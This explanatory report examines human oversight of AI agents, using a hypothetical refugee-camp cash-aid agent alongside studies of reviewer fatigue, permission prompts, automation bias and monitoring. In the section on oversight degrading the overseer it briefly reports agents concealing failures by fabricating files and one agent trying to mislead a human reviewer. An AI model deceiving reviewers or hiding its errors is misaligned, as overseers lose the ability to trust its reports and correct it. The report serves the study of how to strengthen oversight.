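The calculation leaves out delay, anything a family is owed regardless of the size of the harm, and the possibility that caseworkers will overturn correct proposals. If they wrongly reversed 2% of the 225 correct refusals, they would add 4.5 wrongful approvals a week, which is tolerable with these weights. The residents' rule that a person must read every refused file is best treated as a fixed condition. At 12 minutes a file, reading them takes 3,000 minutes, and the formula can then help allocate the remaining 600.

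### Disagreement about what is risky

People may disagree about which actions are risky, even though a risk score seems to measure a fact about an action. Turan (2026) tested this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. Most were deliberately hard to judge. Three simulated reviewers labelled each action as safe, needing approval, or to be blocked. A language model played all three, with instructions to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance.

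Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. Real people might agree more or less than these personas, so 0.52 doesn't measure human disagreement. Still, a caseworker, a donor's auditor and a resident would plausibly score the same application differently.

Turan limits the argument to judgements with no objective answer to check against. Cash aid fits only partly. A careful investigation could usually establish whether a family meets the criteria, but there is no objective answer to how much a wrongful refusal matters. The aid organisation can therefore measure the chance of error from past cases, but has to ask people how serious an error would be.

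The penalties for different errors had a large effect in Turan's own test. The penalty was 50 for letting through an action that should have been blocked, 5 for letting through one that needed approval, and 1 for asking about a safe action. With those penalties and a reviewer who never tires, the best policy was to send almost every action to the reviewer. Turan acknowledges that a ratio less extreme than 50 to 1 would have changed the best threshold.

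An agent's accuracy is also a poor guide to how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the second 29.6%. In a programme with 1,000 cases a week, people would have to review 96 more cases with the first system. The second system's errors were probably easier to pick out in advance. An aid organisation choosing between two agents should ask how well each one's scores separate its wrong proposals from its right ones, as well as how many it gets right.

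### When more review catches less

Turan then dropped the assumption that the reviewer never tires. The simulated reviewer now catches every dangerous action until it reaches a set number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, each review lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, that chance falls to 60% by the 45th review and 20% by the 65th.

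Escalating too little lets dangerous actions through because nobody sees them, and escalating too much lets them through because the reviewer is worn out. The best rate in the model lies between the two:

| Capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
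| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed that fatigue makes reviewers worse with every request, but did not measure it. Turan acknowledges that the poor result of sending every request to a reviewer follows from this assumption. The simulation is still useful for showing how large the effect could be.

The figures of 64% and 72% are not targets for anyone else. Turan labeled 83 of the 125 actions, about two thirds, as dangerous, so a good policy had to escalate many of them, whereas only 4% of proposals in the camp are wrong. The camp's calculation supports sending caseworkers fewer files even if they never tire, because they catch fewer errors when they have less time for each file, and fatigue would strengthen that case.

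*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a study in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

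These results are less clear than they look. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start, so some of the decline may reflect who they were rather than fatigue. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces manual approval. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes more generally that researchers have mostly studied artificial checking tasks and are only beginning to look at how people oversee AI in real settings.

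Even so, the early figure is in some ways more worrying than the late one. Testers who had seen few prompts still missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, whereas Turan's model assumes that reviewers start out perfect. Sending people fewer requests would not by itself make them good at judging those requests, and reviewers can miss errors for reasons other than lack of time.

A classifier like Claude Code's would be a poor replacement for the camp's caseworkers. It is designed to flag actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and a refusal based on a misspelled name looks like ordinary work. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. A classifier might help the camp choose which approvals to check, but it couldn't satisfy residents who want a person to read the file.

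### What users do with approval requests

Usage data suggest that many people approve frequent requests without really considering them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and an attentive user would approve most of them too. Stronger evidence is that the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Plans appear less often and describe the agent's goal, so users have more reason to read them and more to object to.

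An organisation can learn more from a reviewer's approval rate once it knows the agent's error rate. About 10% of the agent's refusals in the camp are wrong. If a caseworker approved 97% of the refusals, she objected to only 3%, so she caught at most three in ten of the wrongful ones. The aid organisation could calculate this limit every month from the gate's records.

People also turn off approval requests. Claude Code originally asked for approval by default, and Anthropic's February 2026 usage study examined how people changed that. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Blockchain News reports that the share exceeds 40% among users who have completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in roughly 9% of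 turns compared with 5% for new users.

The two trends fit together if experienced users stop approving each step and start watching the work as a whole. That would be a move from human in the loop to human on the loop, which may be sensible for a programmer, who can often undo a bad edit. The interruptions could also come from experienced users giving the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often. Either way, watching the work as a whole would be a poor model for refusals, because a caseworker has to stop a wrong refusal before it takes effect.

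People sometimes approve an agent's requests without considering them, and sometimes the requests give them too little information to decide well. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, including wiped drives and lost personal documents, and the rest described possible attacks or weaknesses. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the action would do; some reports involved both.

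A typical uninformative prompt shows a short, routine-looking command to run a setup script. The script could contain anything, and the user would have to read it to find out. Reports like these show that a person can approve an action without having any realistic chance of judging it. They can't show how often approval prompts fail, because nobody complains about prompts that work.

In the camp, the equivalent would be a prompt that asks a caseworker to approve "update record 4471, field 12". The prompt would not show that approving the update will refuse cash to a family of six.

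Zhong and colleagues also propose asking the user for approval less often. They built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. When the agent finishes, the user sees which files it added, changed, renamed or deleted. The system still asks before the agent reads something sensitive, because a leak can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without the system, with fewer requests to the user. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed separate from the real files until the user decided whether to accept them.

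The camp could combine its requests in the same way. If a caseworker reviewed an application's name corrections and proposed outcome together, they would get one meaningful request per family instead of five or six trivial ones. Combining many families into a single request is different, as the history of one American insurer shows.

### Approving in bulk at Cigna

Cigna, a large health insurer, used a review process called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis") to check whether its rules allowed payment for the treatment on a claim, given the patient's diagnosis. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors could use the system to reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Cigna had used it for more than a decade by then, and insurance executives told the reporters that similar systems existed throughout the industry.

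*Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, a summary by Becker's, reports that the investigation found Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that they would click and submit, and that 50 claims took about 10 seconds. At the reported average, 300,000 denials would take about 100 hours of doctors' time, and the camp's 250 weekly refusals would take five minutes.

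Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In a statement quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), the company said that PxDx speeds up payment for common, relatively cheap tests and treatments and uses neither AI nor an algorithm. It also said that nobody is denied care, because the review comes after treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra even when Cigna denies a claim.

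Whether or not that is accurate, PxDx was not an AI agent, but it is a useful historical example. The process had an approval step run by a qualified person, and the records presumably showed a doctor's decision on every claim. The reported review times made those decisions look like a formality. An organisation that records only who approved and when could not easily find such a problem in its own work, which is why it is useful to record how long the file was open.

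Expected harm depends on how much each error harms the patient and on how many errors there are. Cigna's defence also makes sense on the first count, since brief review may be reasonable when an error does little harm. But if 1% of 300,000 denials were wrong, 3,000 claims would be affected in two months, and a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on each denial is unlikely to find them.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Cigna argued that its process met a requirement for a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue. Judge Dale Drozd rejected a reading that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", as Hilton reports, finding that it conflicted with the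 plan's plain language.

The ruling only partly favored the patients. Drozd dismissed their claims for wrongful denial of benefits because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, according to Courthouse News. Three plaintiffs also lost their other claims after a Cigna medical officer stated that PxDx had not been used on them. Drozd was deciding only whether the case could proceed, so he did not establish what Cigna's doctors had done. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm.

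The case is still open. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August removed another plaintiff, leaving two. On 24 August the parties filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). If the judge approves it, the plaintiffs will have until 29 October 2026 to argue that they can represent a whole class of patients, and Cigna will have until 11 January 2027 to oppose them. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A separate class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

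### More agents, the same reviewers

A plan that fits the caseworkers' week may no longer fit if the agent's workload grows. At the same refusal rate, the camp's agent would propose 300 refusals if it prepared 1,200 applications instead of 1,000. Reviewing those refusals carefully would take all 3,600 minutes available and leave none for checking approvals. With any more applications, the caseworkers would have to rush their reviews or fall behind.

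Suppose the organisation adds a second agent that handles another 1,000 applications a week. Together the agents propose 500 refusals a week, but the caseworkers can review only 300 carefully, at 12 minutes each. If they keep to that pace, the queue grows by 200 files a week, and after five weeks 1,000 families are waiting, about 100 of whom qualify for the cash. If they speed up to review all 500, they have 7.2 minutes for each and will presumably miss more errors.

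*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) for Australia's industry department, lists human oversight becoming overloaded before people can intervene as one way such systems fail. The overload can grow faster than the number of agents if the agents give one another work. If a registry agent wrongly merged two households, the cash agent might reopen both applications and a third agent might draft new letters, so one mistake would produce several approval requests.

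*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate their work. This works as long as the number of people keeps up with the number of steps, but organisations often adopt agents so that they don't have to add people as the work grows.

The aid organisation could prevent saturation by letting the agents propose only as many refusals each week as its caseworkers can review properly. Once the agents reached the limit of 300, they would stop preparing new applications that could end in a refusal, and the organisation would have to hire more caseworkers to speed up. The agents would look less productive, and families at the back of the queue would wait longer. But everyone, including the donor, would see the delay, whereas hurried reviews would hide the problem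 by producing wrongful refusals instead.

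## Whether the reviewer can catch a wrong proposal

If the camp limits its agents to 300 refusals a week, the caseworkers have 12 minutes for each file, but they need more than time. A caseworker has to know the eligibility rules and the camp well enough to notice a mistake. She also needs information that doesn't come from the agent, such as the family's form and the registry. She must have the authority to reject a proposal, and doing so must not count against her. Dan Leiva, who advises companies on AI, argues in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* that nobody will stop a process if stopping it brings a penalty. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* explains that the European Union's AI Act requires people who oversee high-risk systems to have competence, training and authority, but a caseworker with all of these may still fear for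 her job or lack time.

A reviewer may need quite specific knowledge, such as a language. The camp's comparison of review plans assumed that caseworkers catch errors equally well in every language. Suppose few of them read the minority language, so they catch only 20% of the wrongful refusals of minority-language families but 90% of those of other families. They would stop 12 of the 25 wrongful refusals each week, but only three of the 12 would involve minority-language families. About 8.4% of eligible minority-language families would still go without cash, compared with 0.2% of everyone else. The minority's rate would be about 50 times everyone else's, up from six and a half times before review. Review would leave no group worse off, but most of the benefit would go to families whose language the caseworkers share.

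### Skill and readiness to reject

A count of caught errors doesn't show why a reviewer missed the others. She may be unable to tell wrong proposals from right ones, or she may have doubts and approve anyway. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, measures the two separately:

Sensitivity: d′ = z(share of wrong proposals rejected) − z(share of right proposals rejected)

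Criterion: c = −½ × [z(share of wrong proposals rejected) + z(share of right proposals rejected)]

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. A d′ of zero means the reviewer rejects right and wrong proposals equally often, so her decisions don't help tell them apart. A positive c means she leans towards accepting.

Suppose three caseworkers each review the same 250 proposed refusals, of which 25 are wrong. The last column uses the residents' weights, in which a wrongful refusal is ten times as bad as a wrongful approval.

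| Reviewer | Wrong refusals rejected | Right refusals rejected | d′ | c | Correct outcomes | Harm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 25 | 0 of 225 | – | – | 225 | 250 |
| Caseworker A | 20 of 25 | 45 of 225 | 1.7 | 0 | 200 | 95 |
| Caseworker B | 10 of 25 | 6 of 225 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 229 | 156 |
| Caseworker C | 10 of 25 | 90 of 225 | 0 | 0.25 | 145 | 240 |

B and C catch the same number of wrongful refusals but need different help. B can tell right proposals from wrong ones as well as A can, so she may only need permission to act on smaller doubts. C needs training or better information, because telling C to reject more would reverse more decisions at random. If the aid organisation looked only at how often each reviewer rejects a proposal, C would seem the most vigilant, with 100 rejections to B's 16.

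Reviewer A lowers the share of correct outcomes from 90% to 80% because she approves 45 families who don't qualify, but her review leaves the least harm by the residents' weights. A manager who judged her on accuracy would tell her to reject fewer proposals.

In the camp's earlier figures, the reviewer catches 90% of wrongful refusals and reverses only 2% of correct ones. This gives a d′ of about 3.3, roughly twice that of A and B, which may be optimistic even with 12 minutes per file.

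Signal detection also requires a right answer to compare decisions with. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that overseers under the Act must protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy, and that it's unclear whether an overseer in a hiring case would have to adopt the provider's interpretation of fairness. Without a settled standard, it is hard to show that the machine's output led the overseer to a wrong decision. In the camp, whether the agent treats language groups fairly depends on the margin that residents chose.

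### How a proposal changes the reviewer's judgement

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two resulting kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong suggestion, as when a caseworker approves a refusal despite a clerk's note giving another spelling. An error of omission is overlooking a problem because the system didn't flag it. The research reviewed in the paper links overreliance to complex tasks and time pressure, and links lower overreliance to having to answer to others for one's decisions.

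Anchoring depends on the order in which people see information. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people agreed with an AI system more often when they saw its decision before forming their own. A caseworker who opens a file already marked "refuse" may read it looking for reasons to refuse.

She may also lack situation awareness, which means perceiving and understanding what matters in the situation. A caseworker who handled an application herself would remember that the registry search failed twice and that the clerk seemed unsure. A caseworker who receives the finished proposal has to reconstruct this from a log. The Parliament Magazine gives an extreme example from 2018, when a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in the United States. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes when it alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late for even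 a skilled operator to prevent it.

Bainbridge's irony of automation is that a more capable system leaves its operator with less practice and a poorer grasp of the situation, which makes the operator less able to step in when the system fails. If the camp's agent improved until only one refusal in 100 was wrong, the caseworkers would review two or three wrongful refusals a week instead of 25, and those few would probably be the hardest to spot.

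People can also show the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which they ignore a system's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when the advice is better than their own judgement. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where a person could in principle know the answer, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do. Deciding cash eligibility is closer to diagnosis, so automation bias seems the more likely problem in the camp.

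### When a person and an AI system decide together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with an AI system performed better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

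The average combines two opposite results, and the difference matters for oversight. When the people were better than the AI system, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI system was better, adding people made the result 0.54 worse than the AI system's alone. In over 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's input, much as a caseworker does.

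One set of experiments shows both patterns with the same interface and equally accurate AI:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment over the AI system's. People who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews couldn't tell which of the system's answers to overrule. This explanation is a hypothesis, but it fits the idea that a reviewer's sensitivity to wrong answers comes from knowing the field.

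*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later study by the same team, covers 420 papers on generative AI and finds much the same pattern. Combinations of people and AI did 0.53 better than people alone and 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments measured the AI system alone. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The agreement with the older analysis is still notable, since the two share almost no studies.

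These results make it important for the camp to know how accurately caseworkers decide without the agent. If they would decide refusals less accurately than the agent, their review could lower overall accuracy. But overall accuracy counts every error equally, and caseworker A lowered it while sparing 20 families a wrongful refusal. Caseworkers who are worse than the agent on average may also be much better at one kind of case, such as names that clerks spell in several ways. Finding those cases would help the organisation more than finding out who is better on average.

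### Reviewers and discriminatory advice

Policymakers often expect a human reviewer to stop discrimination as well as ordinary mistakes. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested this in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe how 528 members of the public, who served as the applicants, first added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants, and earned more if an applicant they chose performed well.

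About a third of the professionals made their choices without AI. Another third saw recommendations from an AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told both groups with AI which kind of system they had, and warned the last group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. Without AI they had somewhat favoured women. With the fair system that preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory one it turned into a preference for men. The fair system did not remove the bias by nationality.

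The professionals didn't follow either system closely, so automation bias doesn't explain this well. Even when a system graded one applicant two steps higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, which Gaudeul and colleagues interpret as algorithm aversion. The professionals were willing to reject advice, but their rejections didn't depend on whether the advice was discriminatory. Urging them to overrule the system more often wouldn't have made them better at telling the difference.

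Participants in the experiment earned money for choosing good performers and nothing for choosing fairly, and most would have earned more by following either system completely. This limits what the results show about people's values, though many real jobs have similar incentives. The 13 participants interviewed described their role as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. A caseworker in the camp may likewise put her manager's worry about fraud ahead of a community standard that she regards as somebody else's document. To prevent this, the aid organisation would have to make the standard part of her instructions.

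### Screeners who overrode a faulty score

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from a computer fault at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County in the United States. Since August 2016, hotline staff have had a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20 according to the risk to the children. Staff decide whether to send someone to investigate, but for the highest-risk calls they need a supervisor's approval not to. After launch, the county discovered that some data had reached the tool incorrectly, often as zeros, so staff had seen wrong scores.

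De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what the staff had done. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families whose displayed score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range. The staff had evidently noticed risks that the displayed score left out.

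They were less good at noticing scores that were too high, and investigated overestimated calls less often only in the highest range. They investigated 66% of all calls that the tool marked for mandatory investigation and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. If every rejected mark counted as a judgement that the tool was wrong, their d′ for these calls would be about 0.24 or slightly more, far below caseworker A's 1.7. This understates their skill, because a correctly calculated score was only one of their reasons to investigate. But they still gave families only modest protection from investigations wrongly prompted by a faulty score.

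De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary the conditions, so they can only suggest why the staff did well. The staff could open the records the tool had misread and had time to do so. They had also learned to judge calls before the tool existed. It is unclear whether people hired later would do as well.

The tool also gave no explanation with its score. One might have exposed the fault, but if it had neatly summarised the wrong data, it might have persuaded staff not to look further. The camp's caseworkers would face that risk every day, because the agent that proposes a refusal also summarises the file.

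### Supervising an agent that hides its mistakes by accident

Agents produce finished work that looks right, so reviewing it differs from checking a score. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, its code contained an error that the checks missed, which the researchers call a silent defect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

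Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The researchers traced where the other attempts stopped:

| Stage reached | Attempts, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than the compulsory check | 65 |
| Examined a risk relevant to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it this way | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. Most of those who missed a defect had therefore made some effort, but many reran an example they already had or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds. A routine check could easily miss this, but participants could find it by reading the code closely or running a targeted test, such as a charge followed by an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Similarly, a caseworker could work just as hard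 checking the agent's arithmetic on household income and never try another spelling of the family's name.

Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 attempts that missed the defect, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Successful attempts took 10.8 minutes on average and unsuccessful ones 5.8, though fixing the code presumably accounts for part of the difference. A caseworker's signature, or even her sincere assurance, is therefore poor evidence that she would have noticed a mistake.

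Programming skill helped. Beginners fixed about 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. If this holds more widely, organisations should choose reviewers who know the work, not just people who are used to AI.

The tasks were short, the researchers had planted the defects, and success ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so 39% is not a general rate. One participant said they would have checked more if the work had been more serious. Caseworkers would have that reason to check, but they can't test a refusal by running it. At a 39% catch rate, the camp's 12-minute reviews would catch no larger a share of wrong proposals than was assumed for 3.6-minute reviews in the camp's calculation.

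A reviewer who notices that something is wrong still has to identify the error and fix it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a computer, treats locating and defining an error as a separate problem. In the coding experiment, participants recognised four defects but did not manage to fix them. A caseworker who only feels uneasy about a refusal has to work out what is wrong before she can correct the file.

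Developers who supervise agents usually have more chances to catch a wrong proposal than the camp's caseworkers do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers, who set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. The caseworkers only review the result, so they first see each case after the agent has interpreted it.

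### Whether using agents weakens the people who check them

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these difficulties get worse over time because "oversight degrades the overseer". In their view, reliable oversight requires knowledge of the work, critical judgement and an understanding of the current situation, and people keep these abilities by using them. An agent takes over the tasks that provided the practice, so its overseer gradually becomes less able to judge its work, which is Bainbridge's irony applied to agents.

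Mitchell and colleagues also argue that if a developer trains an agent on people's approvals, tired reviewers who accept fluent explanations teach it to write them. Its proposals then become easier to approve without becoming more accurate. They also cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files. The UK's AI Security Institute has reported that an agent tried to mislead a human reviewer, who refused.

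The evidence for the different parts comes from different kinds of technology:

| Claim | Older automation | Chatbots and writing tools | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who only monitor lose track of the situation | Decades of research on operators | Less direct evidence | Developers report feeling distant from code they must review |
| Skills fade without practice | Bainbridge's argument of 1983 and later studies | Early measurements of brain activity in people writing essays with AI | Mostly users' own reports |
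| Careless approval makes the system worse | Not applicable | People prefer models that flatter them | A possible loop, not an observed one |

Loss of skill is therefore plausible, but the best evidence for it predates AI agents. Lower brain connectivity during an AI-assisted essay doesn't show that the writer will be worse at finding errors next year. In interviews before the coding experiment, one person told Dissanayake and colleagues that "my coding skills are getting rusty", which is a reason to investigate but doesn't measure any loss. The experiments in *AutoAnalysis* don't establish what happens to skills over time either. Mitchell and colleagues themselves call for more research on this.

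The coding experiment gives the argument mixed support. Skilled programmers caught more defects, as the argument requires. But frequent users of agents did no worse than others, which is evidence against the idea that heavy use quickly damages people's judgement. The experiment had 36 participants, who reported their own experience, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

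Some people expect users to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, often while it is still working. This difference shows that overseeing agents is harder, but not that people can't learn to do it. Mitchell and colleagues partly accept another objection, that better tools would help, but they worry that explanations need attentive readers and can themselves be wrong or anchor the reader's judgment.

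Experienced caseworkers in the camp might not forget much, since they would still read 250 refused files a week. The greater danger is probably that new caseworkers never learn the work. Fern Halper, an industry analyst, told TechTarget something similar about call centres, where AI agents take over the simple work that would have taught junior staff to handle difficult cases. A new caseworker in the camp would mostly see refusals, nine out of ten of them correct. She might never get a clear idea of what an ordinary eligible family's file looks like, and she could not fall back on memories of doing the job without the agent.

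### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

Even a skilled reviewer may approve too many proposals if the form makes rejection tedious. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which applies rules to immigration records and recommends next steps to officials. Staff accept or reject each recommendation, and rejecting one reportedly required more explanation than accepting it.

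The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator for data protection and freedom of information, that IPIC only makes recommendations, does no profiling, and has no targets for how many recommendations staff accept or reject (ICO, 2024). In November 2024, the ICO decided that the department could withhold some of the information that a member of the public had requested about the rules (ICO, 2024). The campaign group Privacy International took its objections to the same regulator in August 2025 (*ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, 2025).

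Extra paperwork for rejections raises the amount of doubt an official needs before rejecting a recommendation becomes worth the trouble, even though it doesn't make her worse at recognising a bad one. This could turn a reviewer like A into one like B. The Home Office says it sets no targets, but the form can discourage rejection without them.

It is reasonable to ask reviewers to explain rejections, since their reasons can help improve the tool. Allegheny County also made rejection harder, by requiring a supervisor's approval, but its staff still declined to investigate about a third of the calls marked as mandatory. Making rejection harder therefore doesn't always make staff follow the tool. Judging the effect of IPIC's form would require the rate at which staff rejected recommendations and an independent judgement of how many recommendations were wrong. If the camp's form requires a reason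 for either approval or rejection, it keeps a record of reviewers' reasons without favouring approval.

### Helping reviewers catch more

Mitchell and colleagues list about 20 remedies, drawn from research on automation, psychology and interface design, but do not test them on agents. The argument for each remedy therefore depends on evidence about the problem it is supposed to solve.

Anchoring has the most direct remedy. The caseworker reads the file and records her own outcome before the software shows her what the agent proposed. If the two outcomes differ, another caseworker can review the file. This process also gives the organisation an independent record of how often the agent is wrong. However, the caseworker can no longer save time by starting from the agent's conclusion, and some evidence suggests that people dislike systems that stop them from relying too much on AI.

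The organisation should also put the source documents beside the proposal. Access to the original records is one of the most likely reasons for the good results in Allegheny County. An explanation from the agent is less certain to help. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect. Their newer analysis links explanations to larger gains over people working alone, but it can't show that the explanations caused those gains. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could see how much gender and nationality had counted in each grade, but the discriminatory system still influenced them.

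Planted cases can test whether caseworkers catch wrong refusals. The organisation invents families who clearly qualify, prepares wrong refusals for them, and mixes these cases with the real files. If the caseworkers catch 15 of 25, their true catch rate is probably between 40% and 80%. That range is wide, but caseworkers' signatures alone give no estimate of how many errors they catch. The planted cases take about 300 minutes to review at the usual pace, so the organisation might spread them over several months. They should include minority-language names, and the software must keep them out of the payment system.

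Knowing that some files are false may also make reviewers more alert. In the coding experiment, participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. One participant said the results made them suspect a trap. The increase may partly reflect practice, and alertness may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the latter group, so this is only weak evidence that reminders need to be frequent, and it doesn't show how frequent.

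Tests of this kind can turn into workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues warn, and staff may learn to score well on them without reviewing any better. It would be better to respond to a missed case with a break or more training than with discipline. Measures of activity are especially likely to mislead. In the coding experiment, participants who fixed a silent defect spent 62% of the time without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, so software that rewarded constant activity would have favoured those who missed the defect.

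Caseworkers could counter the loss of skill by spending some days assessing applications from the beginning without the agent, which would also give new staff a way to learn. The camp can fit some of this practice into its existing plan, in which caseworkers read all 250 refusals and 50 randomly chosen approvals. Software could mix those approvals with 50 of the refusals and hide the agent's proposal on all 100 files. Without the refusals, caseworkers would know that the agent had approved every file. They would read no more files than before, although each of the 100 might take longer without the agent's summary.

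A caseworker learns little from practice if nobody tells her whether she was right. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained about this lack of feedback, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data about their own performance and possible biases. In the camp, a caseworker could learn each month which of her refusals later proved wrong. Someone would have to reinvestigate a random sample of the refusals that families never complain about.

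None of these remedies will help much if a caseworker is penalised for acting on what she has noticed. If her manager counts completed files, a caseworker who spends 25 minutes finding the right spelling of one family's name looks half as productive as a colleague who approved the refusal and moved on. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing such targets and keeping review away from anyone who gains when the organisation approves the agent's output. The aid organisation could also set aside separate time for difficult files, so that finding a mistake doesn't put her behind on the next file.

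## Who monitors the agent after deployment

Even a skilled and well-supported caseworker sees the camp agent's work one file at a time, so she can't spot patterns across cases or learn that a family she approved never received its money. Other people have to look for such problems while the agent is in use, and at least one of them needs the power to stop it.

### What each party can see and stop

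Seven parties could monitor the camp's agent:

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One application and its documents | A single proposal | Patterns across many files |
| Deployer's operations team | Logs, queues and counts by language | The whole agent, by cancelling its key | What happens to families afterwards |
| Provider | The model's behaviour, perhaps across several customers | A model version | Whether a family really qualified |
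| Automated monitor | Every logged action, within seconds | An action, if the software lets it | Errors that look like ordinary work |
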